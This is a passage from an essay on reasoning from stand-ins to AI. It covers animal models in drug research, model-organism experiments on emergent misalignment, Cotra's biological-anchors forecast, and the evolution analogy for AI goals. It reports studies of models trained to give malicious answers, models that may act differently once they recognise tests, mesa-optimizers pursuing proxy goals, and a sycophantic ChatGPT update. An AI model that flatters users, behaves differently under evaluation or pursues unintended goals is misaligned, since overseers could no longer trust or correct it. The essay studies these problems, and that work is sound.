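The second kind seems to be common. *Publication Bias in Reports of Animal Stroke Studies Leads to Major Overstatement of Efficacy* (Sena, van der Worp and colleagues, 2010) analysed 1,359 experiments on 16 stroke treatments, involving almost 20,000 animals. Only 2% of the publications reported no significant effect on the amount of damaged brain tissue. Sena and colleagues estimated how many disappointing results had gone unpublished. Imprecise experiments should err about equally in both directions, but those with large benefits greatly outnumbered those with small ones. The researchers added 214 hypothetical experiments to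 restore the balance, which reduced the average benefit from 31.3% to 23.8%. The method is approximate, since publication bias is not the only possible cause of such an imbalance.

Weak design can also make a drug look more effective than it is. Researchers who know which animals got the drug may judge those animals' results more favorably, and researchers who choose which animals get it may pick the healthier ones. *Prof Benchie and Dr Athena* describes an analysis of 290 studies on animals or cells. The odds of a significant result were about five times as high in studies with neither random assignment nor blinded assessment as in studies with both.

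These biases lower the approval rate, because drugs that never worked enter human trials and fail there. Their effect on the concordance ratio is harder to predict. The ratio falls if only the animal results are inflated, but it stays close to 1 if early human results are inflated too, and then part of the agreement comes from errors the two sets of results share.

Sueur argues that better experiments won't eliminate the difference between animal and human results, since the benefits seen in animals tend to shrink when the experiments become more rigorous. This doesn't follow, because if a careful experiment finds that a drug does nothing for mice, and the drug also does nothing for people, the mouse result correctly predicted the human one. To measure the real difference between species, reviewers would have to compare careful animal studies with careful human ones.

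Some differences between animal studies and human trials have little to do with species. Researchers often test stroke drugs on young, healthy animals, while most patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received drugs after about 9.5 minutes and people after about 19.4. Researchers could correct such differences without learning anything new about biology.

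### Two mouse models of nerve disease

Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease in which the nerve cells that control the muscles die. Without treatment, infants with the severe form never sit up and die before the age of two. They lack a working copy of the gene *SMN1*, so their cells make too little of a protein that those nerve cells need.

People also carry a near-copy of the gene, *SMN2*, but a change of one letter makes it a poor substitute. Cells first copy a gene into RNA, then cut out some segments and join the rest. With *SMN2*, they usually also cut out a segment called exon 7, which makes the protein short and unstable. *Nusinersen* (Singh, Ottesen and Singh, 2026) reports that only 10 to 20% of the RNA copies keep this segment.

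*History of development of the life-saving drug "Nusinersen" in spinal muscular atrophy* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers removed the mouse's own gene and inserted human *SMN2*. Mice with two copies lived for about ten days, while mice with four had a normal lifespan and milder symptoms. Patients with more copies of *SMN2* also tend to have milder disease, so researchers could check part of the analogy in people before they had a drug.

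Nusinersen is a short strand of 18 chemical letters that sticks to the RNA beside exon 7 and keeps away proteins that would cause the cell to drop that segment. Because the mice carried the human gene, the drug acted on the same sequence in them as it would in patients. Two injections under the skin soon after birth raised the median lifespan of severely affected mice from 10 days to 250. Monkeys are much more closely related to us, but they lack *SMN2*, so researchers could use them to study the drug's safety and how it spread through the body, but not whether it worked.

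The drug did work in people. *Nusinersen versus Sham Control in Infantile-Onset Spinal Muscular Atrophy* (Finkel, Mercuri and colleagues, 2017) compared treated infants with infants given a sham procedure. The risk of death at any given time was 63% lower in the treated group, and none of the 37 infants in the control group met the trial's standard for progress in movement, according to the Institut de Myologie's *Nusinersen improves survival and motor function in infantile-onset SMA* (2017).

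Even these mice, a good model of the disease, were an imperfect guide to how drugs would work in people. Injecting the drug into their brains less than doubled their lifespan, yet it helps infants, who receive it by injection into the spinal fluid. Sodium butyrate, an earlier candidate, also prolonged the lives of affected mice, but Qiu and colleagues report that the early drugs of this kind failed in clinical trials.

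Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) also destroys motor nerve cells, and researchers study it in mice with a human gene defect, this time in the gene *SOD1*. *Improving translational studies* counts more than 1,000 papers on these mice, many of which reported drugs that prolonged the animals' lives. At the time, only one of those drugs, riluzole, had succeeded in clinical trials, and it extends patients' lives by a few months on average. *Shortcomings in the Current Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Trials and Potential Solutions* reviews 18 randomised trials, 14 of which followed positive results in *SOD1* mice. None of them produced an effective drug.

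The main difference was that researchers knew patients with spinal muscular atrophy shared one cause. They could trace the disease from the gene to the missing protein, and they aimed the drug at one known step. But only about 10% of ALS cases run in families, and about 20% of those involve *SOD1*, so the mouse has the defect found in roughly 2% of patients. Using it for the other 98% means assuming that the disease takes the same course whatever started it. Many of the mouse experiments also used too few animals or ignored differences between litters and sexes, so we can't attribute all the failures to that assumption.

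### The extrapolator's circle

ALS researchers would have liked to know in advance whether their mouse was a good model. This is hard to know because of a problem the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that an animal is a good model for some effect, it seems we must already know how the effect comes about in people, in which case we don't need the animal. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, explains why the obvious solutions don't work. One is to assume that results carry over unless there is a known reason why they shouldn't. This makes extrapolation easiest to justify for people who know little about either species, because they will know of few differences.

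Steel proposes comparative process tracing, in which researchers work out the chain of steps that leads to the effect in the animal, then compare animal and human only at the steps where an important difference is likely. Steel's example is aflatoxin, a poison that causes liver cancer in rats but, as far as experiments showed, not in mice. People exposed to it get more cancer, but that could have other causes, and researchers can't ethically test it on volunteers.

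Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The first stage of metabolism is similar in all three. In the second, mice neutralise the poison very effectively, while rats and people do not. The remaining poison attaches to DNA in rat liver cells and produces a characteristic mutation, which researchers also found in human cells grown in a dish. So they established that the rat was the better model without observing the whole process in a living person.

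Steel recommends comparing late steps in particular, because a difference anywhere earlier should show up there. The antibody TGN1412 shows how comparing only early steps can mislead. It was designed to activate immune cells called T cells by binding to a receptor, CD28. It caused no obvious severe effects in monkeys, but in 2006 all six volunteers who received it in a London trial became critically ill. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports a later comparison using 25 monkeys. The outer part of their receptor was identical to the human one, and the antibody bound to monkey and human T cells about equally well. But the monkey cells did not show the rise in calcium that signals activation, a difference that a comparison of binding alone would have missed.

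Comparative process tracing therefore requires knowing where to look for differences and having some access to the target. The aflatoxin researchers had human cells and health records. Researchers have no such access to AI systems that don't exist yet, so the method can't break the circle for future AI as it does for inferences from rats to people.

Researchers can still trace how a fault arises in one existing model, decide which steps a larger model or a new training method is most likely to change, and check those steps in each new model. If the same steps keep appearing, that raises the credence *x* in a shared mechanism. In Bartha's terms, this would be incremental support at most, because the next model may be the first to differ.

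A change can also alter the process that researchers have traced. Steel describes an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village harvest rice twice a year. Almost everyone gained at first, but landowners then had to harvest faster, so they rented machines instead of hiring their poorer neighbours. Greater capability could have a similar effect in AI. Once a model can recognise a test, for example, its behaviour in tests may no longer predict its behaviour elsewhere, even if the link held for every earlier model.

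### Small AI models with a deliberate flaw

AI researchers have borrowed the biologists' term "model organism" for an AI model that they deliberately train to have a flaw so they can study it. One such flaw is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) recounts how they trained models to answer harmless programming requests with code that contained hidden security holes. The models then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in large models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and much weaker in smaller ones.

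Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues made the flaw easier to study in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions for extreme sports instead of insecure code. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent, compared with 67% for an earlier model trained on the code. The effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They also produced it with a rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that shifts a layer's output along a single direction without changing the original parameters.

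Narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour even in small models and without extensive retraining. Experiments on small models also need little compute. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* uses them to test ways of preventing this misbehaviour during training, much as researchers screen drugs in mice.

But the experiments can't show how often ordinary training will produce such a flaw, because the researchers put it there. A mouse with human *SMN2* has a defect that doctors had already found in patients, but nobody knows whether future AI will have the defect that Turner and colleagues created. Their models may be more like the *SOD1* mouse, which faithfully copies a rare cause of ALS. Capable models have since misbehaved without anyone intending it, but not necessarily for the same reason.

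A treatment that works on an inserted flaw may fail on one that arises by itself. Whether it carries over depends on the mechanism, which researchers are still investigating. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* cites evidence that a small number of internal features are enough to explain emergent misalignment, and that researchers can increase or reduce it by adjusting them. It also cites an argument that narrow training weakens the effects of the model's earlier safety training. If that is the main cause, the result should depend heavily on how developers did the safety training, which future developers may do differently. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) takes up the more basic question of whether the finding is reliable in the source system.

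Researchers could apply Steel's method by looking for the internal features in a much larger model that misbehaved without any deliberate flaw, and testing whether suppressing them stops the misbehaviour. If it did, the small models would have passed the kind of check that rats passed for aflatoxin, at least for that larger model.

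## Brains as a yardstick for the computing power AI needs

Some researchers use brains and evolution to estimate when AI will match people. Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known such forecast in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, which here means AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody could afford it. Nobody has built transformative AI, so researchers can't check the date yet, but they now have several years of data on the trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms that the forecast also depends on.

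The idea is older than Cotra's report. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg pioneered forecasts based on how many operations the brain performs each second. Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI with human-level general abilities would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted the late 2020s. These forecasts were based on the computing power needed to run a mind. Cotra instead estimated the computation needed to train one, which is far greater because a network has to work through an enormous number of examples.

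### How much computation training would take

An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Cotra estimates that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. She assumes that a transformative AI built with the methods of 2020 would need about ten times as many, because those methods were probably less efficient than the brain. If this AI resembled existing neural networks, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

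Training it would then take

*operations = F × H × KPᵅ*.

Here *F* is the number of operations per second of experience, *P* is the number of parameters, and *KPᵅ* is the number of examples the network needs. Cotra takes *K* to be about 1,700 and *α* to be about 0.8, based on existing networks, so a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples. *H*, the horizon length, is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether the network did well on one example.

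Cotra applies the formula to a network that learns new video games as quickly as a person does. Suppose this takes a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ operations a second, and each training example is an hour of play. The network needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ examples of 3,600 seconds each, or about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so Cotra wasn't surprised that nobody had done it.

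Cotra was least sure of *H*. A network that answers customers' calls can learn from feedback within minutes, but it may take years to find out whether a research project was a good idea. She thinks a transformative AI would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Natural selection shaped that ability over generations that lasted months or years, so training might need equally long horizons. But developers can reward good intermediate steps, much as adults praise children for doing their homework, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones.

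Three of Cotra's six anchors use the same brain-sized network with different horizons. The middle values for these horizons are about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year, and they lead to median estimates of 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸ operations.

The genome anchor keeps a horizon of years but assumes far fewer parameters, about as many as the human genome has bytes (750 million). The reasoning is that evolution searched among compact genomes, which then built large brains, so it never had to set each connection separately. The median is 3 × 10³³. Cotra doubted this anchor because it implies that a network that learns new video games would have cost only about $2 million in 2020, yet several groups had tried and failed to build one.

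The lifetime anchor starts from the number of operations one brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, the total is 10²⁴. AI systems learn much less efficiently than brains. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading. Cotra therefore multiplied the estimate by about a thousand. She then raised the median again, to 10²⁸, because companies could already afford the smallest amounts of computation in the range and would probably have built transformative AI if those were enough.

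For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons, roughly 600 million years ago. She assumed about 10²¹ animals were alive at any moment, each with a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm. Together they would perform 10²⁵ operations a second for 10¹⁶ seconds, or 10⁴¹ in all. Some later accounts give 10⁴⁵, which is not in Cotra's report and is hard to reconcile with the energy available. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much computation the energy Earth receives from the Sun could support at the efficiency of a human body or a human brain. Their upper limits were 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations, both below Cotra's figure.

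All six anchors assume that a neural network needs roughly as much computation as a brain or evolution did to acquire the same abilities, after a correction for efficiency. Cotra gave a 10% probability that even the evolution anchor was too low. She did not go higher mainly because AI had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than evolution used. DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar used about 10²³ operations in training, which the world's nervous systems would perform in a fraction of a second.

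### From computation to a date

The amount that developers can afford grows when they spend more or when chips get cheaper. Better algorithms have a similar effect, because they achieve the same result with fewer operations. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy combines these in a single measure:

*effective compute = software × physical compute*.

If an operation with 2025 software achieves as much as ten did with 2020 software, the same chips provide ten times the effective compute.

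When effective compute grows by a constant factor *g* each year, the wait until it rises from *C* to the required amount *R* is

*years = log(R/C) / log(g)*.

In 2020 the largest training runs used about 10²³ operations. Suppose transformative AI requires 10³⁴, close to the estimate that Cotra thought most likely. Training runs would then have to grow by 11 orders of magnitude. If they grow by a factor of 3.6 each year (0.556 orders of magnitude), roughly the rate Cotra and Davidson expected, this would take about 20 years. At the rate the research group Epoch AI later measured, a factor of 10.7 each year (1.029 orders of magnitude), it would take about 11 years.

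The table applies both rates to all six anchors. Cotra gave the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that all six anchors are too low.

| Anchor | Median requirement (operations) | Weight | Year reached at 3.6× a year | Year reached at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 2034 | 2028 |
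| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 2039 | 2030 |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of months to years | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

The highest requirement is ten trillion times the lowest, but at the faster rate effective compute grows by that much in about 12 years. Each extra factor of ten in the requirement adds 1.8 years at the slower rate and about one year at the faster. The estimated date is therefore much less sensitive to errors about brains than to errors about growth.

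Cotra's own model uses a wide range around each median, and it slows the growth in spending as training runs start to take up a noticeable share of the economy. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the model gives an 8% chance that the necessary computation will be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra's overall median for transformative AI was 2050, and she moved it to 2040 in 2022.

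### Which trends Cotra got right

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the forecast with what has happened since, using an analysis by John Crox that checked Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions against Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025. Both forecasters were close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. Their main mistake was to expect algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the real figure was about 3. They also ignored the fact that training runs would get longer, which made a smaller difference.

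This error accounts for most of the difference between the two rates in the table. If we change only the 1.3 to a 3, total growth rises from a factor of 3.6 a year to about 8.3, and the wait for 10³⁴ operations falls from 20 years to 12.

Cotra's figure came mainly from one study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that the requirement had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with a halving every two to three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers can improve quickly on a narrow, well-defined benchmark, whereas nobody could directly measure progress towards transformative AI.

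Later research pointed the other way. Progress was up to ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, where researchers had already found most of the large improvements. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by then, and frontier AI was a hard one. So the forecast's most damaging inference from a stand-in was from one kind of AI to another, rather than from biology to AI. Both kinds were neural networks, which may have made the comparison look safer than it was.

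Her model also limited how much algorithms could improve in total. For the anchor she considered most likely, the limit was a thousandfold gain by 2100. At a threefold gain each year, AI developers would reach that limit in a little over six years.

Cotra had acknowledged these weaknesses. She described the estimates as "very much in flux" when she announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), and in the report she identified algorithmic progress as the component she had spent the least time on.

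Other forecasters did worse with the same model. In 2022 a tournament asked superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, about several trends Cotra had used. Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model, left the biological estimates alone, and got a date of about 2090. The superforecasters had expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch's estimates showed that developers had already spent more than that on a run by 2023. Cotra had predicted $1 billion for 2025. The superforecasters did expect faster algorithmic progress than Cotra, with the computing power needed for a given result halving every 1.6 years, but their question was about image classification.

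### How well the biological estimates did

Alexander concludes that the anchors held up well and that errors in the trends made the forecast date too late. As evidence, he reports that when Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, which extends Cotra's by adding the acceleration from AI doing AI research, the date moved to 2030.

Crox changed both the growth rates and the amount of computation required in Davidson's model. In the version he started from, AI could automate the whole economy around 2040. The new growth rates alone moved this date to late 2034. Crox also cut the computation required from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², because he judged that AI systems from late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. This change alone moved the date to 2032. With both changes, the date was late 2028 in the central version and 2030 on average across Crox's scenarios.

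According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson set the original requirement by the same method as Cotra. About half of the correction therefore came from replacing the biological estimate with a judgment about existing AI. That judgment is uncertain, since Crox based the 2.5% on little data. But if it is roughly right, the biological estimate was several thousand times too high, and Alexander judges it too leniently.

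The horizon lengths are difficult to score. Alexander observes that models could already do most tasks that take people a few seconds, and in early 2026 were about to reach tasks that take a day. They have since passed that point in software work. He infers that the shortest-horizon anchor is ruled out, because models can do tasks that take seconds and transformative AI hasn't arrived. The measurements he cites, by the testing organisation METR, are of how long a task a model can complete. He confuses this with Cotra's *H*, which is how much experience it takes to judge one training example. She expected that training on short examples might produce skills that work on long tasks, and language models do much of their learning by predicting the next few letters of a text. If a model trained mostly in that way can do a day's work, this is evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

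The lifetime anchor has fared worse, and its median now looks too low. If effective compute grew as fast as Epoch estimates, it passed 10²⁸ operations around 2025, yet the world economy did not start to grow at 30% a year. This doesn't refute the anchor, because Cotra gave it a long tail of higher values. The weighted average of the biological estimates was probably too high, even though at least this one was probably too low.

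In *Open Thread 422* (2026), Alexander passes on another objection from David Schneider-Joseph, who noticed that Cotra had based the correction for efficiency on comparisons between nature and technology. For example, dialysis machines are less efficient than kidneys, and solar panels are more efficient than leaves. Most of these comparisons have little to do with machine learning and would have given a similar answer in 2000 or 2040, but the result was supposed to describe the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a baseline that is off by five years is off by a factor of 243.

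Froude could measure the friction he had to correct for in his ship models, but Cotra had no evidence that close to her subject when she adjusted for the gap between brains and neural networks. This objection doesn't apply to her figure for the number of training examples, which she took from the neural networks of the time.

### What the critics got right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the method in 2021. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected researchers to discover a new approach that would make calculations about the old one irrelevant. A steady gain in efficiency couldn't represent such an advance. He also thought AI would come sooner. *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander's earlier essay on the dispute, mentions that Yudkowsky had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Holden Karnofsky, who then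 led Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of the criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how developers would build transformative AI.

Yudkowsky now looks closer than Cotra on the date, but whether he was right about the reason is disputed. Alexander argues that no new approach has replaced training ever larger neural networks, and that progress has stayed smooth enough to measure. But he sees a bend in the trend around 2024, when developers began letting models reason at length before answering.

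A reply to Alexander the same month argued that this was the sort of change Yudkowsky had meant. Each earlier generation of OpenAI's models had used about a hundred times as much training computation as the one before, while GPT-5 probably used at most ten times as much as GPT-4 and was still much better. This is a fair point against a forecast based on training alone, because Cotra's formula leaves out the computation models use while answering. But Yudkowsky had predicted a change that would make such calculations useless. Models that reason at length are still neural networks trained by gradient descent, and Epoch's corrected numbers are still useful.

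The same reply also criticized estimates of this kind more generally. If someone multiplies five guesses, each wrong by a factor of about two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. This fails when one of the guesses has no connection with the quantity it stands for. The writer thought the nematodes were such a case, since the computation inside individual worms has no obvious bearing on how human intelligence evolved.

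Alexander's defence is that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Removing every anchor except the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's median date. This defence applies only to the median, because the extreme anchors largely determine how much probability Cotra's model gives to very early and very late dates. Those probabilities matter to anyone who has to prepare for AI.

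Two other critics focused on the model's inputs. One, the blogger Nostalgebraist, complained that the model looked elaborate but depended almost entirely on Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computation. Nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things and had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers. The assumption that failed was the one about algorithmic progress, not Moore's law.

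Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research made the criticism that has held up best. Cotra had used a range of values for the computation required but single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices, which Hobbhahn argued made the model overconfident. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, also expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did. Because growth rates compound, even a modest range for them would have given much more probability to early dates. The model gave less than 10% probability to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

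### Forecasts in 2026

Forecasters still use effective compute, but some have stopped using brains to estimate how much of it AI needs. In its original model, the AI Futures Project based the requirement on METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. The forecasters extended the trend in those measurements to the point where a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They still have to assume that the trend will continue, but their evidence now comes from AI systems, and they can check the trend against each new one.

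Any forecast based on effective compute still depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra misjudged. In the data Alexander cites, effective compute grew 10.7-fold each year because physical computation grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became 3 times as efficient.

If algorithms improved only twofold each year, effective compute would grow 7.2-fold a year, and reaching 10³⁴ operations would take about 13 years from 2020 instead of 11. If algorithms improved fivefold each year, it would take about 9 years. Algorithmic progress is the hardest part of this growth to measure, because forecasters can only infer it from what models achieve, whereas they can count chips and spending.

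In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates slightly earlier, and its forecasters felt somewhat more confident because their modelling and evidence had improved. According to Alexander, they had guessed that AI would need to complete tasks lasting a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own improvement. In February 2026, he said current forecasts for AI with human-level general abilities ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Later dates came mainly from people who expected present methods to fail.

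## Human evolution and whether AI will want what it was trained for

Cotra used evolution to estimate when AI might match people. Other researchers use it to predict what such an AI would want, and some conclude that it would want things its developers never intended. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever led organisms to leave more copies of their genes, through their own offspring or those of their relatives. Biologists call this inclusive genetic fitness.
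2. Human beings, whom this process produced, don't aim at genetic fitness. They want food, sex, friendship, status and children, because ancestors who wanted those things tended to leave more descendants.
3. The world has changed, and satisfying these wants no longer leads so reliably to reproduction. People use contraception, and they eat ice cream because a taste for sugar and fat once helped their ancestors survive.
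4. Developers train an AI by favouring whatever scores well on some measure. The AI may come to want things that merely went along with a high score during training, and may go on pursuing them when the two come apart.

### From a 2019 paper to a 2025 book

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the technical terms for this argument. It calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for parameters that reduce a network's error. The resulting network may be one too, for example if it compares plans before acting. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer,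 with "mesa" meant as the opposite of "meta". Its objective can differ from the one the developers used in training, just as what humans want differs from genetic fitness.

They illustrate this with an AI agent that learns to find its way through mazes. It earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. Two objectives then fit its experience equally well:

*O₁ = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise*

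*O₂ = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise*

The developers can't tell from the agent's scores which objective it has learned. If they put it in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may navigate skilfully to the red objects. Its abilities have carried over to the new maze, but the intended goal has not.

Hubinger and colleagues used evolution only to explain these ideas. In a footnote, they called it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they didn't expect it to survive close scrutiny. Eliezer Yudkowsky relied on it more heavily in a 2022 essay, which Quintin Pope quotes in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities.) Yudkowsky argued that training on even an exact, simple objective doesn't produce a mind that pursues it, because this "is what happened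 in the only case we know about", human evolution.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the evolution analogy central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes the book's conclusion that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it.

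Yudkowsky and Soares give the reasoning behind this in the book's online supplement. Suppose developers train an AI to paint a barn red. It may come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from the owner, any of which would get the barn painted. They argue that people reproduced for similarly indirect reasons. When sperm and egg banks made it possible to have hundreds of offspring, hardly anyone rushed to use them.

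The supplement also reports an online poll of more than 1,500 people, which Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers not to take too seriously. It asked whether respondents would pay one dollar to have a million children around the world each be born with one of the respondent's chromosomes, and only 51% accepted. Yudkowsky and Soares equate the offer with having 21,739 children by dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. But a child inherits only 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the offer was equivalent to about 43,000 children, which makes the refusals even more striking. At a price of $10,000, a small fraction of the cost of raising one child, 30% accepted.

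### What a single case can prove

The weak conclusion is that a process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. One example is enough to prove this, and even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), an essay hostile to the argument, accepts it. The strong conclusion is that AI training will probably produce such a mind, that nobody can predict what it will want, and that the result will be disastrous. Human evolution happened only once, so it can't show how often selection produces such a mind.

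Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need further premises. They argue that some problems will be hard to notice and fix, especially those that appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. They concede in the book that the situation would be different if every problem showed up early and had an easy solution. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares says it should be uncontroversial that people trade genetic fitness off against other things, but he considers it more controversial that the future would go badly if an AI cared about goodness only the way people care about fitness.

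Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AIs with alien motives might still be reliable enough to use, including in situations unlike their training. But he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on this with AI smarter than people.

Some critics deny that people turned out badly by evolution's standard. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that intelligence made the human species enormously successful. If intelligent species tended to lose interest in reproducing, the essay says, we should find the ruins of extinct animal civilisations. The absence of such ruins is weak evidence, because as far as anyone knows only one species has ever built a city. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues more convincingly that most people want there to be future people much like themselves, and that this is close to what selection favours,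 since selection acts on heritable traits rather than on particular molecules.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *A lot of people want kids* that people value things related to fitness, such as family, but not their genes. They expect that most parents would eventually accept a hypothetical treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with other molecular machinery and makes the child immune to disease. This example is less persuasive if the machinery passes on the same traits, but falling birth rates also support their argument. In the most industrialised regions, women had roughly three to four children on average in 1950 and two or fewer in 2023. The human population is still enormous, so people's wants have served reproduction well until now, but they are serving it less well as technology offers more ways to satisfy them.

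Everyone already knows that people use contraception, so Bartha's doubt about familiar facts applies here. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* suggests an answer. If people had turned out to pursue genetic fitness consciously, almost everyone would find this reassuring about AI, so the opposite outcome should worry us at least a little. This reasoning is sound if both outcomes were possible. But if features peculiar to evolution made the actual outcome inevitable, that outcome is no evidence about a process without those features. The main objections are attempts to show that it was inevitable for this reason.

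### Were modern humans trained in the past?

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023), an essay mainly about culture and sudden jumps in ability, argues that ancestral and modern people are separate training runs, in which similar learning systems received different data. Each brain learns throughout its owner's life, rather than being trained in the ancestral environment and then used unchanged in the modern one. Contraception and ice cream seem to show what happens when a system is shaped in one environment and then used in another, but on this view they reflect the difference in data, which would also lead two copies of a network to behave differently.

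Pope uses ice cream as an example of how rewards shape preferences in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Evolution gave people reward circuits that respond strongly to foods like ice cream. When someone eats ice cream, these circuits make that person more likely to seek it out again. Without that reward, the person wouldn't acquire the preference. Pope's lesson for developers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admits that this isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward functions whose exact behaviour they don't know.

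*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that separate training runs are not reassuring, because AI developers also keep training new systems on new data with new methods. If what a system wants depends on the details of each run, good results with one model don't guarantee good results with the next. A commenter on *My Objections* argued that an AI may also come across an opportunity that never arose in training, so its developers had no chance to withhold the reward for taking it. Another commenter pointed out that in the ancestral world, a taste for nourishing food and a taste for anything sweet and fatty led to the same choices, much as seeking doors and seeking red things did in the training mazes.

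Pope is right about brains, but a person's reward circuits do fit the original story. Selection shaped them under ancestral conditions, and they now operate, almost unchanged, in a world with ice cream. AI developers create a similar arrangement when they train one network to predict which answers people will approve of, then use its scores to train another. In 2025 an update made OpenAI's ChatGPT extremely sycophantic, which S.K., a commenter on the forum LessWrong, blames on a reward function biased towards flattery.

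The ice cream example is therefore a good warning that a measure of success can fail in new conditions, but much weaker evidence that an AI will want something other than what its developers actually rewarded.

### The narrow path through the genome

Barnett and colleagues, who work at the AI company Mechanize, object that natural selection and gradient descent act on different things. Selection can change behaviour only by changing genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the network that produces the behaviour. Barnett and colleagues compare this to the difference between training a program that trains networks and training a network directly. Surprising results from the first method are weak evidence about how predictable the second will be.

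Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, put the human genome at about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes, which is 6 billion bits. If the brain has at least 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, close to the figure behind Cotra's forecast, the genome has at most one bit for every 50,000 synapses. It can't specify most connections individually, so it has to specify how the brain will learn.

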